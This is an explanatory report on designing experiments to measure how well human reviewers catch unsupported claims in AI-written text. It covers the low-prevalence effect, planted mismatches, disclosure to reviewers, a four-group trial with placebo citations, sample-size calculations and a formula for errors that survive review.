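A reviewer should flag a claim when the evidence they see is at least β times as likely for an unsupported claim as for a supported one. If a false alarm wastes 5 minutes, a miss wastes 50, and 11 percent of claims are unsupported, β is (0.89 / 0.11) × (5 / 50), or about 0.8. If half the claims are unsupported, β falls to 0.1, so a sensible reviewer would flag claims on much weaker evidence. The catch rate in an experiment full of errors may therefore be a poor guide to the catch rate in ordinary work.

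### Why people miss rare errors more often

People looking for something rare tend to miss it even when they can recognise it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which lowering the share of displays with a target from 50 to 1 percent raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 percent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

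Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations, meaning they wanted more evidence before saying they had found one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, didn't clearly change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

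The same thing is less certain to happen when people check citations. The shift was larger when people learned after each display whether they had been right, which reminded them that targets were rare. Reviewers seldom get such feedback. When people sort ambiguous items without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect, because they start counting milder cases as what they are looking for. A reviewer who finds no plain misquotations might likewise start flagging loose wording.

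But when unsupported claims are rare, reviewers may also stop opening sources. Someone who has opened ten sources and found ten supported claims has good reason to expect the eleventh claim to be supported too. The visual search experiments showed people every display, so they can't measure how many sources reviewers would leave unopened.

### How many mismatches to plant

It is safest to make errors about as common in the test as in the work it represents. In a report with 40 claims, four or five seeded mismatches come close to the 11 percent rate that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in Google's AI summaries. The other claims need to be supported, because if 11 percent of them were already wrong, adding five mismatches would roughly double the error rate.

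Five mismatches per person are enough to compare groups of reviewers, but individual scores are too crude to rank people. Someone who catches 30 percent of mismatches in the long run still has a 17 percent chance of missing all five (0.7⁵). In addition, d′ can't be calculated for someone who catches none or all of the mismatches, because z is then infinite. A common correction, which Caruso and colleagues used, replaces a hit rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of errors in the test. With five errors, this raises the rate from 0 to 10 percent, which is a large adjustment.

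Planting more errors would give a better measure of checking but could change how people behave. Becker and colleagues tested this using probes, which are displays with a planted target. In one experiment, students saw 250 ordinary displays, 10 percent of which contained a target, with or without 50 probes mixed in. The probes raised the share of displays with a target to 25 percent, and students who saw them found more of the targets in the ordinary displays.

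The benefit was narrow, since people got no better at finding an O when every probe contained a T. A company that planted only wrong numbers might therefore train its reviewers to look for wrong numbers but leave them no better at spotting an exaggerated conclusion. Becker and colleagues concluded that probes worked by making targets seem more common. If so, planting errors regularly could keep reviewers alert, but the catch rate would measure how they perform when they expect planted errors.

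Other research offers less support for seeding as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of cancer screening, inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity beyond what two screeners achieved.

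### Making the mismatches realistic

A planted error is a poor test if people can recognise it from the writing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports an audit of 50 contradictions that a language model inserted into papers. Human raters thought 34 percent of them didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences, but only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-generated.

Hiding the evidence is one way to test for this problem. In another part of *DiscoveryAgent*'s evaluation, AI auditors looked for 25 altered claims among 50. With the research record, the strongest auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. Without the record, its score fell to 0.268, so most of the alterations were hard to detect from the text alone. An experiment on citations could show a small group of people the claims without sources and drop every mismatch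 they easily spotted.

Planted errors can also be too easy to find. The AI models found nearly all of Litvak's first set, so Litvak made later errors subtler, partly by deleting information. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. A test made up only of changed numbers would not reveal this weakness. No one knows how closely Litvak's mix of errors resembles the errors in real papers.

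For AI citations, researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by using claims that an AI system actually misattributed, as confirmed by people who checked them against their sources. These claims have the wording and subtlety of real errors. Researchers would still need to include enough overstatements, omissions and misattributed numbers to represent the errors reviewers will face.

Reviewers may also use AI to do the checking. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft with planted errors together with its source, it corrected all of the errors in each of 15 runs. A reviewer could therefore get a perfect score by pasting the draft and source into a chatbot, without comparing them. Researchers who want to measure human checking would have to prevent this. A company that allows such tools at work should allow them in the test and report the result as that of a person with an AI.

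### Telling reviewers and removing the errors

Planting errors involves deception and can put false statements into circulation. The studies have handled disclosure differently. Greenhalgh didn't know about the eight-error trial at the time, whereas Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers in advance that the manuscripts were part of a study. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the researchers got permission from the original papers' authors before inserting ten errors into each manuscript, and published the full list afterwards.

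According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require airports to use a system that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it wasn't real, so nobody searches the bag for it.

Reviewers could agree to have mismatches planted in some of their documents, without learning which documents or how many. This makes them more suspicious than usual, but it is fairer than testing them secretly. After a reviewer submits a decision, the organisation can reveal the mismatches and explain any the reviewer missed. Revealing them claim by claim would show the reviewer how common they are, which could affect the rest of the test.

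Publishing a planted mismatch would cause the kind of harm the test is supposed to prevent. Reviewers will miss some of the mismatches, so removing them shouldn't depend on the reviewer. Before the review begins, the organisation needs a clean copy of the text and a list of every change. After the review, it should publish the clean copy with the reviewer's corrections of real errors added.

### An experiment with four groups

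A randomised experiment could test whether attached sources help reviewers or mainly reassure them. The participants should be professional document reviewers. Each would receive the same AI-written report with 40 claims, a folder of all the relevant documents, and the same amount of time. They would approve or flag each claim and give a short reason for each flag.

For each reviewer, software would replace five of the claims with mismatches drawn at random from a pool of 20, so that the result didn't depend on five particular errors. People would already have confirmed that the documents support every other claim. The groups would differ only in what came with the claims:

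- **No sources:** the reviewer has the report and the folder.
- **Placebo citations:** each claim has a normal-looking link to an irrelevant document in the folder, much like the random citations that Ding and colleagues used.
- **Ordinary links:** each claim has a link to the right document.
- **Exact passages:** each link opens the document at the relevant passage and highlights it.

For a mismatched claim, the two kinds of genuine link would lead to the document or passage that seems to support the claim but doesn't. Some mismatches should be visible in the highlighted passage, and others only in the paragraph after it. The experiment could then test whether linking to exact passages helps reviewers catch the first kind of error but causes them to miss the second.

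A diligent reviewer in the placebo group will discover that the links are irrelevant and might flag every claim for that reason, which would look like a series of false alarms. The instructions should therefore ask reviewers to judge whether anything in the folder supports the claim, and to report bad links in a separate box.

The primary outcome would be the catch rate, reported together with the false-alarm rate. The two hypotheses predict different catch rates.

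| If sources... | Placebo citations compared with no sources | Ordinary links compared with no sources | Exact passages compared with ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make checking easier | About the same | Higher | Higher |
| Mainly reassure | Lower | Lower | No higher |
| Do both | Lower | Could be either | Probably higher |

Counting false alarms helps to interpret these differences. Hits should rise without a matching rise in false alarms if links help reviewers tell good claims from bad ones, but both should fall if citations merely make reviewers less willing to object. Hits might also fall in the placebo group because reviewers wasted time on useless links. Records of which links they opened would help to rule this out, since links that almost nobody opened can't have wasted much time.

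### How many reviewers the experiment needs

Suppose reviewers catch 20 percent of the mismatches in one group and 35 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135

Five judgements by the same reviewer aren't independent, because careful reviewers tend to catch more mismatches than careless ones. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group then needs 243 judgements, or about 49 reviewers, which makes 196 reviewers altogether.

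Doubling the planted mismatches to ten would only lower this to about 38 reviewers per group, because each extra judgement by the same person adds less information. It would also make errors twice as common. Recruiting more reviewers is therefore usually better than planting more errors.

Forty-nine reviewers per group are enough for one planned comparison. The researchers could test all three comparisons in the table and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent by using a stricter threshold for each, which would require about 65 reviewers per group. Reassurance may be harder to detect than help, because a low catch rate can't fall far. Detecting a drop from 20 to 10 percent would take about 71 reviewers per group, even if it were the only comparison.

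### Reporting on a system in use

Experiments can compare designs, but an organisation that already uses an AI system also needs to know how many unsupported claims get through. A simple estimate is

unsupported claims that survive = N × p × (1 − v × d)

N is the number of claims, p the share that are unsupported, v the share that reviewers check, and d the chance that a check leads to the removal of an unsupported claim. For a report with 40 claims, p = 0.11, v = 0.10 and d = 0.8, there are 4.4 unsupported claims to begin with and

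40 × 0.11 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.8) ≈ 4.0

of them survive. Even a perfect check on one claim in ten would leave about the same number. To halve the number of surviving errors with d = 0.8, reviewers would have to check 62.5 percent of the claims.

This calculation assumes that the claims reviewers check are no more or less likely to be unsupported than the rest. If reviewers can pick out risky claims, they will do better. Let r be the error rate among checked claims divided by the error rate among all claims. The formula becomes

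N × p × (1 − v × r × d)

If reviewers check four claims that are three times as likely as average to be unsupported, about 3.3 errors survive instead of 4.0. If all four are unsupported, 1.2 survive. But if reviewers mostly check claims that sound odd, while the errors sound plausible, r could be below 1, and more than 4.0 errors would then survive. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened links about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, which suggests an r of about 1.

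If an organisation's planted mismatches resemble the real errors, the share that reviewers remove estimates v × r × d, so the organisation doesn't have to measure the three separately. Suppose reviewers remove 8 of 100 planted mismatches. If those judgements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 4 to 15 percent, and between 3.7 and 4.2 of the 4.4 real errors in a typical report would remain.

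Researchers should count the errors left in the finished text, because a reviewer can flag an error that nobody then fixes. The main outcome in *PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of AI agents that write and revise papers, is the number of planted errors per paper that the agents have neither corrected nor deleted by the end. This outcome was chosen before the study began.

An organisation should also publish how many supported claims its reviewers removed or weakened by mistake. If 11 percent of a report's 40 claims are unsupported (p = 0.11), 35.6 are supported. If reviewers wrongly removed 2 percent of those, each report would lose about 0.7 sound claims, twice as many as the 0.35 unsupported claims that the checks removed. The checks could still be worthwhile if the unsupported claims include drug doses and the lost ones are background details, so the organisation should publish separate figures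 for claims that could do serious harm.
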